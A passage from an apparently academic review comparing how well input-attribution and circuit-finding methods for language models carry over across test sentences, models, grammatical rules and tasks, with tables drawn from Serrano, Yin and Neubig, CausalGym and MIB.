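Most of the edited texts were in distribution by the 99% criterion described earlier. For the instruction-tuned version of Gemma, between 1% and 11% were out of distribution, depending on the editor and the attribution method, compared with between 20% and 81% when the researchers deleted the words instead.

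They then compared the rankings of attribution methods under seven ways of altering the text, three of which used editors. For the version of Gemma that they had fine-tuned on the same kind of text, all seven gave similar rankings. For the instruction-tuned version, the three editors gave similar rankings, but the rankings from the other four alterations correlated poorly with the editors' rankings and with each other.

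Deletion and masking changed the ranking mainly for the version of the model for which the altered text was out of distribution, which is good evidence that such text can change a ranking. Chance is another possible explanation, because the methods differed less for the instruction-tuned version and so could be reordered more easily. The table gives the results for one editor, with 200 texts per dataset. Each figure is the average percentage of words replaced, and lower is better.

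| Method | Film sentences, fine-tuned | Film sentences, instruction-tuned | Long film reviews, fine-tuned | Long film reviews, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 33.5 | 41.4 | 29.1 | 42.1 |
| Gradient × input | 40.5 | 42.9 | 36.1 | 41.2 |
| Erasure | 35.5 | 40.8 | 32.7 | 43.1 |
| Random | 44.6 | 44.8 | 43.8 | 45.4 |

Gradient norm leads clearly on both datasets for the fine-tuned version. For the instruction-tuned version, erasure leads on one dataset and gradient × input on the other, but by about one percentage point or less. The agreement among the three editors suggests that the rankings were not just noise. But the researchers trained all three in nearly the same way, so some agreement was likely anyway.

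These results are a reason to distrust deletion as a test for off-the-shelf models, but only a weak reason to distrust BLiMP. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh ran every attribution method on intact text and altered the text afterwards to judge the result. In Serrano's test, the attribution itself comes from an odd sentence, and the grammatical annotation used to judge it does not depend on how the model responds to a damaged sentence. A review with every important word masked is also much stranger than a grammatical sentence about a niece on a slope.

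### Classifiers outside their training domain

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, ran attribution methods on intact texts from inside and outside each model's training domain. They fine-tuned BERT to judge the sentiment of one kind of review, such as reviews of musical instruments, then explained its judgements on that kind and two others. They used six training sets, which gave six tests inside the training domain and twelve outside it.

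They used two measures, and higher is better for both. Comprehensiveness is how much the model's confidence in its prediction falls when the highest-ranked words are masked, and sufficiency is how much of that confidence remains when only those words are kept. The table shows comprehensiveness for the model trained on reviews of musical instruments. Scaled attention multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, and DeepLift compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a neutral input.

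| Method | Musical instruments (training domain) | Pantry products |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled attention | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| DeepLift | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Gradient × input | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Attention | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Random | 0.26 | 0.27 |

Scaled attention came first on both measures in all eighteen tests, so a researcher could have picked the best method using any one of them. But DeepLift and gradient × input beat random scores on instrument reviews and not on pantry reviews, so a list of acceptable methods would have depended on which reviews were used. The second-place method on sufficiency also changed in three of the twelve moves to a new domain.

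Chrysostomou and Aletras found that raw explanation scores often rose outside the training domain, although they had expected explanations to get worse. For the model trained on Yelp reviews, gradient × input had a sufficiency of 0.24 on Yelp and 0.41 on film sentences. The random baseline rose from 0.23 to 0.41, so the method lost its small advantage. They therefore recommend using a method outside the training domain only if it beats the random baseline there. Serrano applies the same standard to grammar sentences.

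An advantage of this experiment as evidence about BLiMP is that it kept the model and methods fixed while changing the text. But the new text was ordinary writing on another subject, and it was out of domain only relative to the classifier's fine-tuning data. Text length and difficulty also changed. For example, the Yelp model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell from 96.9 to 86.8 on film sentences. The text had no marked evidence, and both measures remove words, so the scores may partly reflect how the model handles fragments. Serrano's comparison did not include scaled attention, the consistent winner here, and this experiment did not include gradient norm.

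### Methods that locate components

Some explanation methods identify which parts of a model produce a behaviour, rather than which words the model relied on. Researchers also usually choose among these methods by testing them on constructed sentences. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2026) compared two such methods on familiar and new vocabulary, using Pythia and Gemma 3 models.

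In one of their sentence pairs, the sentences begin "The man knows who the teacher liked" and "The man knows that the teacher liked". The first can end there, because "who" is already the object of "liked". The second still needs an object, such as "her". Activation patching, which needs no training, runs the model on one sentence, saves the output of a single component, and inserts it while the model processes the other sentence. If the prediction shifts from "her" towards a full stop, that component carries information about the difference.

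Distributed alignment search is trained on many sentence pairs to find which directions in the model's internal vectors carry the distinction, so it can also learn accidental features of those pairs. To check for this, Kumon and Yanaka generated one test set from words used in training and another from words that were not.

Activation patching gave consistent results on both sets, while the results of distributed alignment search fluctuated considerably on the new words. A researcher who tested only with the training vocabulary could therefore overestimate how reliable distributed alignment search is. For sentences like those with "who", activation patching gave the same pattern on naturally occurring text, where a few attention heads in the middle layers accounted for most of the effect.

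In this experiment, the test text can change which method to choose, but for a reason that applies only to trained methods. The new words were out of distribution for the search method's training data, but not necessarily for the language model. Kumon and Yanaka generated both vocabulary sets with an extended version of BLiMP's scripts, so the experiment does not compare odd with sensible meanings. Gradient norm and gradient × input are not trained on example sentences, so they cannot overfit in this way. Ding and Koehn's procedure could, because they trained a new last layer on Wikipedia text before computing gradients.

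Even without training, the choice of sentences can affect which components a method finds. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that circuits (small sets of components responsible for a task) may not carry over from a fixed template to paraphrases. Different ways of constructing the contrasting sentence can also lead to different circuits for the same task. This does not establish that the best method changes, because all methods could find different circuits on new sentences while the same method remained the most accurate.

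Zhang and colleagues' own method computes gradients on several paraphrases of each input, averages them, and looks for directions that the averaged gradients of different inputs share. Averaging over $M$ paraphrases scales the noise from particular wordings by $1/\sqrt{M}$, so 16 paraphrases leave a quarter of it. On twelve tasks in two small models, they report results comparable to or better than established methods that use activation patching or approximate it.

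Paraphrases could also improve tests of attribution methods. A researcher could write several versions of a sentence with the same subject and verb but different surrounding words, some plausible and some not. Keeping the length and structure constant would separate the effect of meaning from the other differences that complicate the comparisons above. The researcher should keep the scores for each version separate, because averaging them would hide that effect.

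## Whether a ranking carries over to another model, grammatical phenomenon or kind of evidence

Researchers often apply a recommendation from a published test to a newer model and to a question unrelated to subject-verb agreement. Studies so far suggest that these changes affect the choice of method more than odd wording does, although it is often unclear which difference between two tests is responsible.

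### Five models on agreement with distractors

Yin and Neubig tested GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, a similar model with 2.7 billion parameters, on BLiMP sentences with distractors. They used two contrastive gradient methods that Serrano later applied to Llama 2, Mistral and OLMo, so their combined results cover five models.

In their table, Yin and Neubig count the tokens ranked ahead of the first evidence token, so a perfect method scores 0, while Serrano also counts the evidence token, so a perfect method scores 1. The table below subtracts 1 from Serrano's counts, then divides every count by the one for a random order, so a ratio of 0 is perfect and 1 is chance. Neither source reports these ratios.

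| Model | Gradient norm | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| GPT-Neo | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Llama 2 | 0.57 | 1.05 |
| Mistral | 0.45 | 0.93 |
| OLMo | 0.94 | 1.02 |

Gradient norm comes first for four of the five models and effectively ties for first on GPT-2, where it trails by 0.035 tokens. A researcher who picked it for its GPT-2 score would have done well with GPT-Neo, Llama 2 and Mistral, but would have gained almost nothing with OLMo. Gradient × input carries over much less well. It looks as good as gradient norm on GPT-2 but is close to useless on all three of Serrano's models.

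The two tests use somewhat different sentences. Yin and Neubig used the BLiMP set in which the distractor follows a preposition, as in "A sketch of lights doesn't appear". Serrano's sentences also include relative clauses, such as the one about the teenagers who aren't revealing Tina. A random order puts about 2 tokens ahead of the evidence in Yin and Neubig's test and between 2.4 and 2.9 in Serrano's, so her prefixes are probably longer. The rules for marking evidence may also differ.

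Results for gradient × input on GPT-2 also differ between two papers. Yin and Neubig tested a GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, the size of GPT-2 XL, which Ferrando and colleagues tested on the same BLiMP set. Yin and Neubig report a mean reciprocal rank of 0.631 for gradient × input, well above their random score of 0.494, while Ferrando and colleagues report 0.477, slightly below their random score of 0.510. Their gradient norm results are broadly similar, at 0.619 and 0.686 respectively.

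One possible cause is which vector the code multiplies by the gradient. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's word vector. The gradient is the same with respect to the word vector or the sum, so gradient norm is unaffected, but gradient × input changes depending on which of the two the programmer multiplies by the gradient. Whatever the cause, gradient × input may do better on GPT-2 and GPT-Neo in the table because of how Yin and Neubig computed it, not because of the models, so the figures for gradient norm are safer to compare.

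### Size and family

Other studies suggest that a ranking carries over better between sizes of one model than between model families. Ferrando and colleagues found that their own method, ALTI-Logit, best matched the evidence for subject-verb agreement in all six models they tested (three sizes of GPT-2, two of BLOOM and a small version of OPT).

Arras and colleagues found that gradient norm and gradient × input ranked in the same order in both sizes of each model family they tested, with gradient × input ahead only in Llama 3.2. The best method was also the same in both sizes of GPT-2 and of Llama 3.2, but it changed in BERT. There, gradient norm scored slightly higher than AttnLRP in the smaller model (0.718 against 0.705) and lower in the larger one (0.551 against 0.580).

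Arras and colleagues say they cannot yet explain why the families differ so much, since the models have mostly similar components. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) offer a possible clue in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*. A unit is one entry in the vectors that a model passes from layer to layer. For each of BLiMP's 67 sets, they found the 1% of units that responded most differently to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, then set those units to zero. This reduced accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points in Gemma 3 and 13 in Mistral, but by less than 1 in a model from DeepSeek. Models that all handle the grammar well may therefore differ in how much they rely on a small share of their units to do so. If so, a method that measures the effect of small changes could work well on one model and poorly on another. This evidence is only suggestive,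 because the experiment tested units rather than input tokens.

### Why the gradient methods may fail on OLMo

Poor grammar would leave an attribution method little to find, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the results on OLMo. *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models* (Li and Kim, 2026) includes OLMo 7B among 25 models that give BLiMP's grammatical sentences a higher probability than the ungrammatical ones more often than chance. But OLMo could beat chance on BLiMP as a whole and still choose the wrong verb in many of the distractor sentences. In those cases, a faithful method should rank the subject low. Serrano doesn't report the models' accuracy on the distractor sentences.

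If the gradient is at fault, as Serrano suspects, the reason may be that it can be close to zero even for a decisive word. Suppose "niece" contributes $\tanh(s)$ to the model's preference for "has", where $s$ is the strength of the singular signal. As $s$ grows, this contribution levels off near 1. At $s = 3$, it is 0.995, but the slope is only 0.0099. Gradient × input multiplies the slope by the signal, so it estimates the contribution as 0.03. A word with a linear contribution of only 0.1 would be estimated correctly and so would outrank "niece".

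A third possibility is that OLMo relies on cues the annotation leaves out, such as "A" in "A niece". Numerical precision is a less likely cause, since Arras and colleagues found that it made almost no difference to their own scores.

Running erasure on OLMo would help separate these explanations. Erasure would register the full 0.995 in the example above. If it ranked the marked evidence high, the problem would be the gradient. If erasure also ranked it low, the next step would be to look at OLMo's errors and the unmarked words that erasure ranked first.

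### Other rules of grammar

Yin and Neubig also report results for the same models on different grammatical rules, using eleven BLiMP sets. The table gives an example from each of four sets.

| Set | Prefix | Target and foil | Marked evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun gender | Katherine can't help | herself, himself | Katherine |
| Passive with animate subject | Amanda was respected by some | waitresses, picture | respected |
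| Determiner and noun with adjective | Tracy praises those lucky | guys, guy | those |
| Negative polarity | Even these trucks have | often, ever | Even |

The next table gives the average number of tokens that each contrastive method ranked ahead of the evidence, so lower is better. The last two rows add the simpler test in which no adjective separates the determiner from the noun.

| Set | Model | Gradient norm | Gradient × input | Erasure | Random |
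|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun gender | GPT-2 | 0.472 | 0.502 | **0.090** | 0.706 |
| Pronoun gender | GPT-Neo | 0.432 | 0.684 | **0.156** | 0.618 |
| Passive | GPT-2 | **0.754** | 2.782 | 2.122 | 2.940 |
| Passive | GPT-Neo | **0.862** | 2.844 | 2.120 | 2.976 |
| Determiner with adjective | GPT-2 | 3.532 | 2.012 | **1.084** | 2.672 |
| Determiner with adjective | GPT-Neo | 3.814 | 2.950 | **1.176** | 2.672 |
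| Negative polarity | GPT-2 | **0.450** | 0.570 | 0.902 | 1.080 |
| Negative polarity | GPT-Neo | **0.382** | 0.766 | 1.204 | 0.984 |
| Determiner, no adjective | GPT-2 | 2.680 | **1.558** | 2.598 | 2.202 |
| Determiner, no adjective | GPT-Neo | 2.906 | 2.554 | **0.612** | 2.142 |

Erasure wins on pronoun gender and on determiners with an adjective, while gradient norm wins on passives and negative polarity. On GPT-2, gradient norm ranks fewer than one token ahead of the evidence in passive sentences, compared with almost three for a random order. In phrases with a determiner and an adjective, such as "those lucky guys", it ranks 3.5 tokens ahead of the evidence, which is worse than chance. A researcher who had tested only passives would have been confident in gradient norm and missed this failure.

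These gaps are too large to be noise. All the averages in the table are multiples of 0.002, which suggests that each covers 500 sentences. If the difference between two methods has a standard deviation of 2 tokens, the 95% confidence interval for the average difference is about ±0.18 tokens. Among the winners in the table, only gradient norm leads by less than 0.18, over gradient × input on negative polarity with GPT-2.

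On the first four sets, the same method does best for GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. The exception is the determiner without an adjective, where gradient × input does best for GPT-2 and erasure for GPT-Neo.

The same method is best for both models in seven of the eleven sets (64%). Within a single model, the eleven sets form 55 pairs, and the same method is best for both sets in 17 of these pairs for GPT-2 (31%) and 21 for GPT-Neo (38%). So in this data, the best method changed more often between rules than between models. However, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo are fairly similar, and less similar models might share a best method less often.

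### What a method may be picking up instead

A method can do well on one rule for reasons that have little to do with how the model applies it. For GPT-2, gradient × input without a foil ranks an average of only 0.038 tokens ahead of a determiner that comes just before the noun, which is almost perfect. When an adjective comes between them, the average rises to 2.426, not much better than the random baseline of 2.672. This is probably because methods without a foil tend to favour the last token of the prefix, which happens to be the evidence in the simpler sentences.

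In the negative-polarity set, Yin and Neubig mark "Even" as the reason for preferring "often" to "ever" in "Even these trucks have often slowed". But "ever" is wrong there because the sentence has no word like "not" to permit it, and "These trucks have ever slowed" is just as bad without "Even". Gradient norm ranks "Even" high, but this is weak evidence that it identifies what the model relied on, and the ranking may only reflect the word's position at the start of the sentence.

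A method can also beat a random order easily if it favours the kind of word that tends to be evidence. In *NormXLogit*, Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar (2024) tested a ranking that ignores the model's prediction and uses only the length of each token's embedding, which tends to be greater for rarer words. They measured how far a model's confidence in its judgement of a film review fell when they removed the highest-ranked words. For Llama 2, the average fall was 0.299 with this ranking and 0.256 with a random one. Gradient norm and gradient × input produced smaller falls than either, at 0.216 and 0.236.

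A researcher could therefore add two baselines to a test on known evidence, one that ranks tokens by rarity and one that ranks them by position. If gradient norm beats a random ranking on passives but does not beat the rarity ranking, its success on passives is a poor reason to use it for determiners, which are among the most common words in English.

### Shared units for different kinds of agreement

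The best method may also change because a model processes different rules in different ways. Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared the units that responded most to each BLiMP set. Different types of agreement shared far more of these units with each other than with other rules, although most of the units were still not shared. Two sets would share about 1% of their top units by chance. The table shows these figures alongside the number of pairs of Yin and Neubig's sets that have the same best method.

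| Pair of BLiMP sets | Shared units | Same winner, GPT-2 | Same winner, GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same type of agreement | 23% to 69% | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Different types of agreement | 15% to 23% | 10 of 26 | 8 of 26 |
| Agreement and another rule | 6% to 8% | 0 of 18 | 4 of 18 |

The more units two rules share, the more often the same attribution method performs best on both. We would expect this if a method's success depended on the mechanism it has to trace. Researchers could also use shared units as a rough guide to where a ranking carries over, since a test on subject-verb agreement would be more informative about pronouns than about passives.

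But a simpler explanation for the pattern is that two sets of the same type also have the same kind of evidence in roughly the same place. In all four determiner sets, for example, the evidence is a short, common word shortly before the target. The counts are also less independent than they look, because they come from only eleven sets. Only two of the sets test something other than agreement, and one of those is the doubtful negative-polarity set. Leaving that set out changes the counts in the last row to 0 of 9 and 2 of 9, but the proportions stay the same.

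A researcher could separate the two explanations by varying the position and rarity of the evidence within a single rule. For example, "those guys", "those lucky guys" and "those three very lucky guys" test the same agreement at different distances. If the top-ranked method changed among these phrases, we would not need differences in mechanism between rules to explain the results above.

### From grammar to knowledge about books

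Current language models seldom make grammatical mistakes, and Serrano points out that people rarely want to investigate grammar. She therefore ran a test that relies on factual knowledge. In "The book The Catcher in the Rye has Holden as its main character", a model that correctly produces "Holden" has almost certainly used some part of the title. The test treats the title as the evidence and the first token that identifies the protagonist as the target.

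She had each model write its own sentences from two prompts, one with examples, that asked for a book and its protagonist. She marked the titles and names by hand and discarded wrong pairings, such as H.G. Wells as the protagonist of *The Invisible Man*. Such errors were common, whereas the models made few agreement errors. She also allowed each book only once per model, because a model that tended to produce one famous name after the word "protagonist" could otherwise have been right many times without using the title.

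Mistral's set has only 38 sentences. *To Kill a Mockingbird* dominated its 1,000 outputs, which contained just 37 other books with the right protagonist, even though Serrano had raised the temperature, a setting that makes the output more varied. The other two sets have at least 100 sentences each. (The chapter also lists Mistral among the models with at least 100, presumably in place of OLMo.)

The text is not out of distribution by her measure. Average perplexity is 17 for Llama 2, 37 for Mistral and 38 for OLMo, slightly lower than on the agreement sentences the same models wrote. The table shows the fraction of the prefix that a researcher must check to reach a token of the title.

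| Model | Gradient × input | Gradient norm | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Mistral | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| OLMo | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.24 |

Serrano recommended gradient norm for Llama 2 and Mistral on both kinds of agreement sentence, but it is now worse than a random order for every model. Gradient × input does better than gradient norm each time but is close to chance. Her recommendation therefore changes to neither method for Llama 2 and Mistral, and remains neither for OLMo.

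The change is large. The number of non-evidence tokens checked under gradient norm, divided by the number expected by chance, rises from 0.57 on BLiMP to 1.86 here for Llama 2, from 0.45 to 1.98 for Mistral, and from 0.94 to 1.70 for OLMo. Even 38 sentences are probably enough to establish this change. If gradient norm's score has a standard deviation of 0.2 across Mistral's sentences, the 95% interval for its disadvantage against chance is 0.05 to 0.17. By the same calculation, gradient × input is indistinguishable from chance.

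A method that consistently ranks the title below other words is not ranking at random. Serrano does not report which words came first, but her examples suggest some candidates. In one, Mistral generated "The Name of the Wind by Patrick Rothfuss features the protagonist Kvothe", and only the title counts as evidence. But the author's name also points to Kvothe, so a faithful method could reasonably rank "Rothfuss" first and get a lower score for it.

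The marked titles are also imprecise evidence. Every token in a title counts, so a method gets full credit for ranking "The" first in *The Name of the Wind*, although that word barely helps identify the protagonist. Some titles even contain the answer. Serrano's stated criteria would allow Llama 2's sentence "The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes has Sherlock Holmes as its protagonist", where the model could copy the name without having learned anything about the book. A stricter test would mark only the distinctive words of each title, along with authors' names, and score titles that contain the answer separately.

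### Other tasks on the same model

Abbasi and colleagues tested Llama 2 on four tasks that do not involve grammar, fine-tuning a separate version for each. The first three scores in the table measure how much confidence the model lost when the researchers deleted the highest-ranked words, so higher is better. The last measures how well the model still judged the similarity of two sentences afterward, so lower is better.

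| Task | Gradient × input | Gradient norm | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (higher is better) | 0.236 | 0.216 | 0.256 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (higher is better) | 0.442 | 0.419 | 0.421 |
| Whether a sentence answers a question (higher is better) | 0.353 | 0.334 | 0.284 |
| Similarity of two sentences (lower is better) | 0.255 | 0.351 | 0.283 |

Gradient × input beats gradient norm on all four tasks, as it did for Llama 2 in the book test, but gradient norm did better on BLiMP. The recommendation still varies by task, since a researcher would use neither method for sentiment, but either would beat a random order for matching answers to questions.

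The results for sentiment also depend on the model. Both gradient methods beat a random order on BERT and on DeBERTa, a later model of the same type. But comparing these results with those for Llama 2 is less direct, because Abbasi and colleagues masked words in BERT and DeBERTa but deleted them in Llama 2, which has no mask token. Their gradient × input also appears to differ from Serrano's, since they combined the values for each token with the L1 norm, which would remove the sign. The table is therefore stronger evidence that the choice of method depends on the task than it is evidence that Serrano's form of gradient × input is the better method outside grammar.

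Ferrando and colleagues report a case where the leading methods did carry over. Besides agreement, they tested sentences such as "After Lee and Evelyn went to the lake, Lee gave a grape to", where the model should continue with "Evelyn" and the evidence is the earlier mention of that name. ALTI-Logit and their simpler Logit method again matched the evidence better than the gradient methods and erasure. Some methods can therefore keep their lead when the evidence changes, although copying a name from the same sentence is very different from recalling one from training. The test also differed from the book test in keeping the foil.

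### Whether longer prefixes explain the change

The text before the target is much longer in the book sentences than in the agreement sentences. It averages between 18 and 28 tokens, depending on the model, compared with roughly 7 to 11. With more tokens, a method has more chances to rank another token above the evidence.

To check this, Serrano split each book set into a half with shorter prefixes and a half with longer ones. Neither method beat a random order, except gradient × input on the longer half for Llama 2 and on the shorter half for OLMo. For each model, the same method did better in both halves. Prefix length made some difference for Llama 2 and very little for the other two models.

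She concludes that length doesn't account for the new recommendation, though she still advises researchers to match prefix length to the intended use. Her conclusion about length is reasonable but not secure. Even the shorter halves probably contain prefixes longer than those in the agreement sets, so the check provides little evidence about what would happen at 7 to 11 tokens. Also, each half has only 19 sentences for Mistral.

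A more direct check would be to lengthen the agreement sentences, for example by putting "According to the report that arrived on Tuesday morning" before "the niece of the senators". This would make the prefix about as long as a book sentence without changing the rule or the evidence. If gradient norm still found "niece", length could not explain its failure on the book sentences. The added opening should not contain a second noun close to the verb, since that would add a distractor as well as length.

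### The missing foil

For the book sentences, Serrano also dropped the foil and explained the protagonist's name on its own. The book test therefore differs from the agreement tests in both the kind of evidence and the kind of explanation.

Dropping the foil changes what a correct explanation should contain. In "The book The Catcher in the Rye has Holden", the words "The book" and "has" help the model predict a name, so an explanation of "Holden" without a foil should give them some credit. The annotation marks only the title, so a faithful method could lose points for crediting these other words.

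Yin and Neubig's results show how much this can matter on unchanged sentences. For GPT-2, the table gives the average number of tokens ranked ahead of the evidence.

| Set | Gradient norm, with foil | Gradient norm, no foil | Gradient × input, with foil | Gradient × input, no foil | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with distractor | 1.092 | 1.199 | 1.057 | 2.291 | 1.936 |
| Pronoun gender | 0.472 | 1.384 | 0.502 | 1.402 | 0.706 |
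| Passive | 0.754 | 1.080 | 2.782 | 4.004 | 2.940 |
| Negative polarity | 0.450 | 1.160 | 0.570 | 1.374 | 1.080 |

Every score gets worse without the foil. On pronoun gender, gradient norm goes from clearly better than chance to almost twice as bad as chance (a ratio of 1.96). This failure is as large as the one in the book test, even though the text and the evidence stayed the same. For GPT-Neo, gradient norm also goes from better to worse than chance on this set.

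However, the effect of dropping the foil varies by method, set and model. On agreement with a distractor, the set closest to Serrano's BLiMP test, dropping it barely affects gradient norm but makes gradient × input worse than chance. If the missing foil had the same effect in the book test, gradient × input should have worsened more than gradient norm, but the reverse happened. Dropping the foil made gradient norm worse on seven of the eleven sets for GPT-2 and on five for GPT-Neo. Yin and Neubig also report that a foil usually helps more when the evidence is further from the target, which may be the case in some of the book sentences.

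The missing foil could therefore explain much of gradient norm's failure or very little of it. Serrano's two kinds of test fill only half of the design needed to find out:

| | With a foil | Without a foil |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Gradient norm clearly beats chance for Llama 2 and Mistral | Not tested |
| Books and protagonists | Not tested | Gradient norm is worse than chance for all three models |

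Filling the other two cells would not require writing new sentences or marking more evidence. For agreement, the researcher would rerun the methods on "has" without subtracting the gradient for "have". For the books, the foil could be the protagonist of another book in the same set, so that the explanation covers why the model chose "Holden" over "Pip". Both are names, so most of the credit for producing a name should cancel out. Averaging over several foils would be better, because a single foil can introduce an extra contrast. With "Dorothy", for example, the explanation would also cover why the model chose a man's name over a woman's.

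If gradient norm recovered on the book sentences once they had a foil, the kind of explanation would be the main cause of its failure, and a grammar test might still be a fair guide to questions about knowledge. If it stayed below chance with a foil but still worked on agreement without one, the kind of evidence would be the more likely cause, provided the length check had ruled out longer prefixes. Until someone runs this control, researchers who want to explain names without a foil have good reason to avoid gradient norm on these three models, because it has failed at that task. The book test doesn't show whether researchers who use a foil should avoid it too.

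## When a test set not made for the model is good enough

People use "model-agnostic" for two different shortcuts. One is to run the attribution methods on a new model using sentences that somebody else has already annotated, which saves the annotation. The other is to reuse a result, which saves the whole experiment. For example, a researcher might read that gradient norm did best on GPT-2 and apply it to the new model without any test.

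For each model, Serrano's agreement tests led to the same advice on BLiMP as on the model's own sentences, which tentatively supports reusing test sentences across models. Her tests also count against applying one model's results to another, because the same BLiMP sentences led her to recommend gradient norm for Llama 2 and Mistral but neither method for OLMo. She concludes that it is necessary to test the methods on the model one wants to explain.

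Her comparison changes two things at once, since BLiMP is fixed and odd, while the models' own sentences are model-specific and natural. A fixed set can also be natural, like the corpus sentences that Arras and colleagues used. Evidence that odd text distorts the choice of method would therefore be a reason to avoid odd text, but not fixed sets in general.

### What shared benchmarks report

Several benchmarks now run many interpretability methods on the same inputs and several models. Most of them test methods that locate components or directions inside a model, not methods that score input words, so they are only indirect evidence here. But they show how often the ranking of methods stays the same when the model changes.

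In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) applied the same 29 grammatical tasks to nine sizes of the Pythia model, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each explanation method produces a direction in the model's internal vectors that is meant to carry a feature such as grammatical number. To test a direction, they run the model on "The author near the senators" and replace the value along that direction with the value from "The authors near the senators". If the direction carries number, the model's prediction should shift from "is" to "are".

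They also ran a control in which the direction had to make the model produce arbitrary words, such as "dog" and "give" in place of "he" and "she". A method that also succeeds on the control may be forcing an output instead of finding something the model uses. Selectivity is the effect on the real task minus the effect on the control. The table covers five of the model sizes and three of the seven methods, and higher is better. Distributed alignment search trains the direction to change the output. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read the feature from the vectors. Difference in means subtracts the average vector for one value of the feature from the average for the other.

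| Pythia size | Effect: alignment search | Effect: probe | Effect: difference in means | Selectivity: alignment search | Selectivity: probe | Selectivity: difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.04 | 1.84 | 1.38 | 1.24 |
| 70M | 7.60 | 2.70 | 2.12 | 2.87 | 2.86 | 2.15 |
| 160M | 7.93 | 3.13 | 2.23 | 2.93 | 3.27 | 2.34 |
| 1B | 10.74 | 3.66 | 3.17 | 3.34 | 4.24 | 3.09 |
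| 6.9B | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.91 | 2.48 | 3.79 | 2.85 |

All seven methods rank in the same order at all nine model sizes when scored by raw effect. When they are scored by selectivity, alignment search leads up to 70 million parameters, the probe leads from 160 million, and alignment search drops to third from 1.4 billion. The selectivity ranking changes even though the Pythia models belong to one family and were trained on the same data in the same order, which should help a ranking carry over from one size to another.

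*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a larger benchmark, shows similarly mixed results for methods of finding circuits, which it compared on four models. The table gives its results on multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object. Each score measures how far the circuit's behaviour is from the full model's, averaged over circuits of different sizes, so lower is better. The first three methods estimate the importance of connections between components, and the fourth estimates the importance of whole components.

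| Method | Qwen 2.5 | Gemma 2 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections, plain gradient | 0.07 | 0.08 | **0.09** |
| Connections, gradient averaged over inputs | 0.08 | **0.06** | 0.14 |
| Connections, gradient averaged over activations | **0.05** | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Whole components, averaged gradient | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Random circuit | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

The best method is different for each model, but the leads are small and each test set for this task has only 50 questions, so some of these differences may be noise. The large gap between the connection methods and the whole-component method is stable, with all three connection methods ahead in all eleven combinations of model and task that Mueller and colleagues report.

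A result from one model can still be badly misleading when reused for another. Edge activation patching measures the effect of each connection directly instead of estimating it. On a task about which of two people receives a gift, it had the best score on GPT-2 (0.02, where lower is better). On the same task with Qwen 2.5, it scored 0.49, while the plain gradient estimate scored 0.15. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run this slow method on too few examples.

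Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report a competition on the same benchmark, in which a newer method scored 0.02 on GPT-2 and 0.57 on Qwen 2.5. They find no clear winner and say the best method seems to depend on the measure. It can also depend on the task. On a second measure, which rewards finding components that help the model (higher is better), a connection method beat a whole-component method on Llama 3.1 by 2.08 to 0.42 in the gift task but lost by 1.05 to 1.87 in the multiple-choice task.

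### The case for a fixed set

A fixed test set takes less work than one made for the model. Serrano got only 38 usable book sentences from 1,000 of Mistral's outputs, and a new version of the model would need a new set. BLiMP already has enough sentences to distinguish methods whose scores are close, and a program can mark the evidence in them.

A shared test set also makes results comparable. In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) collected 337 studies of what language models know about syntax. They meant to summarise all the findings, but the studies differed too much in concepts and methods, so they based the summary on 25 papers with English BLiMP scores, which they could compare systematically. Results on attribution methods would also be hard to compare if every paper used sentences written by its own model.

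Other people can also check a public test set. Arras and colleagues found the labelling error in the Linzen sentences because they could examine the data. An error in a private set made for one model may never be found.

Researchers choose what goes into a fixed test set, so they can include rare structures, which model-written sets tend to leave out, and see where an explanation method stops working.

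### The case for a set made for the model

A researcher wants to know how a model handles the text it will be used on, and any other text is a substitute. For Llama 2, a researcher who tested only on BLiMP would have ruled out gradient × input, although that method did about as well as gradient norm on the model's own sentences.

Tokenisation can also make a test pair unusable. A contrastive explanation compares the first token of the target with the first token of the foil. Suppose a model has a single token for "disgust" but splits "disgusts" into "disgust" and "s". The first tokens are then identical, so the difference between their scores is zero and every word in the prefix gets an attribution of zero. Dropping such pairs solves this for one model, but two models may then keep different pairs, which makes their results less comparable.

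Mueller and colleagues avoided the problem in the gift task by using only names that are a single token in every model. They could not do the same for arithmetic because Gemma and Qwen split numbers into separate digits, so they left both models out of that part of the circuit comparison. A test set made for one model can use whatever words suit its tokeniser.

*RuBLiMP* compromises by using 25 models to filter a single set of Russian sentence pairs. It takes sentences from Wikipedia, news and books, and drops any that a statistical test flags as probable training text for at least one of the models. The test looks at the least probable tokens in a sentence, assuming that training text contains few very surprising ones. This leaves natural text that can be used with many models. But the filter removes the sentences that are least surprising to the models, which moves the set somewhat out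 of distribution.

### Whether the model has already seen the test

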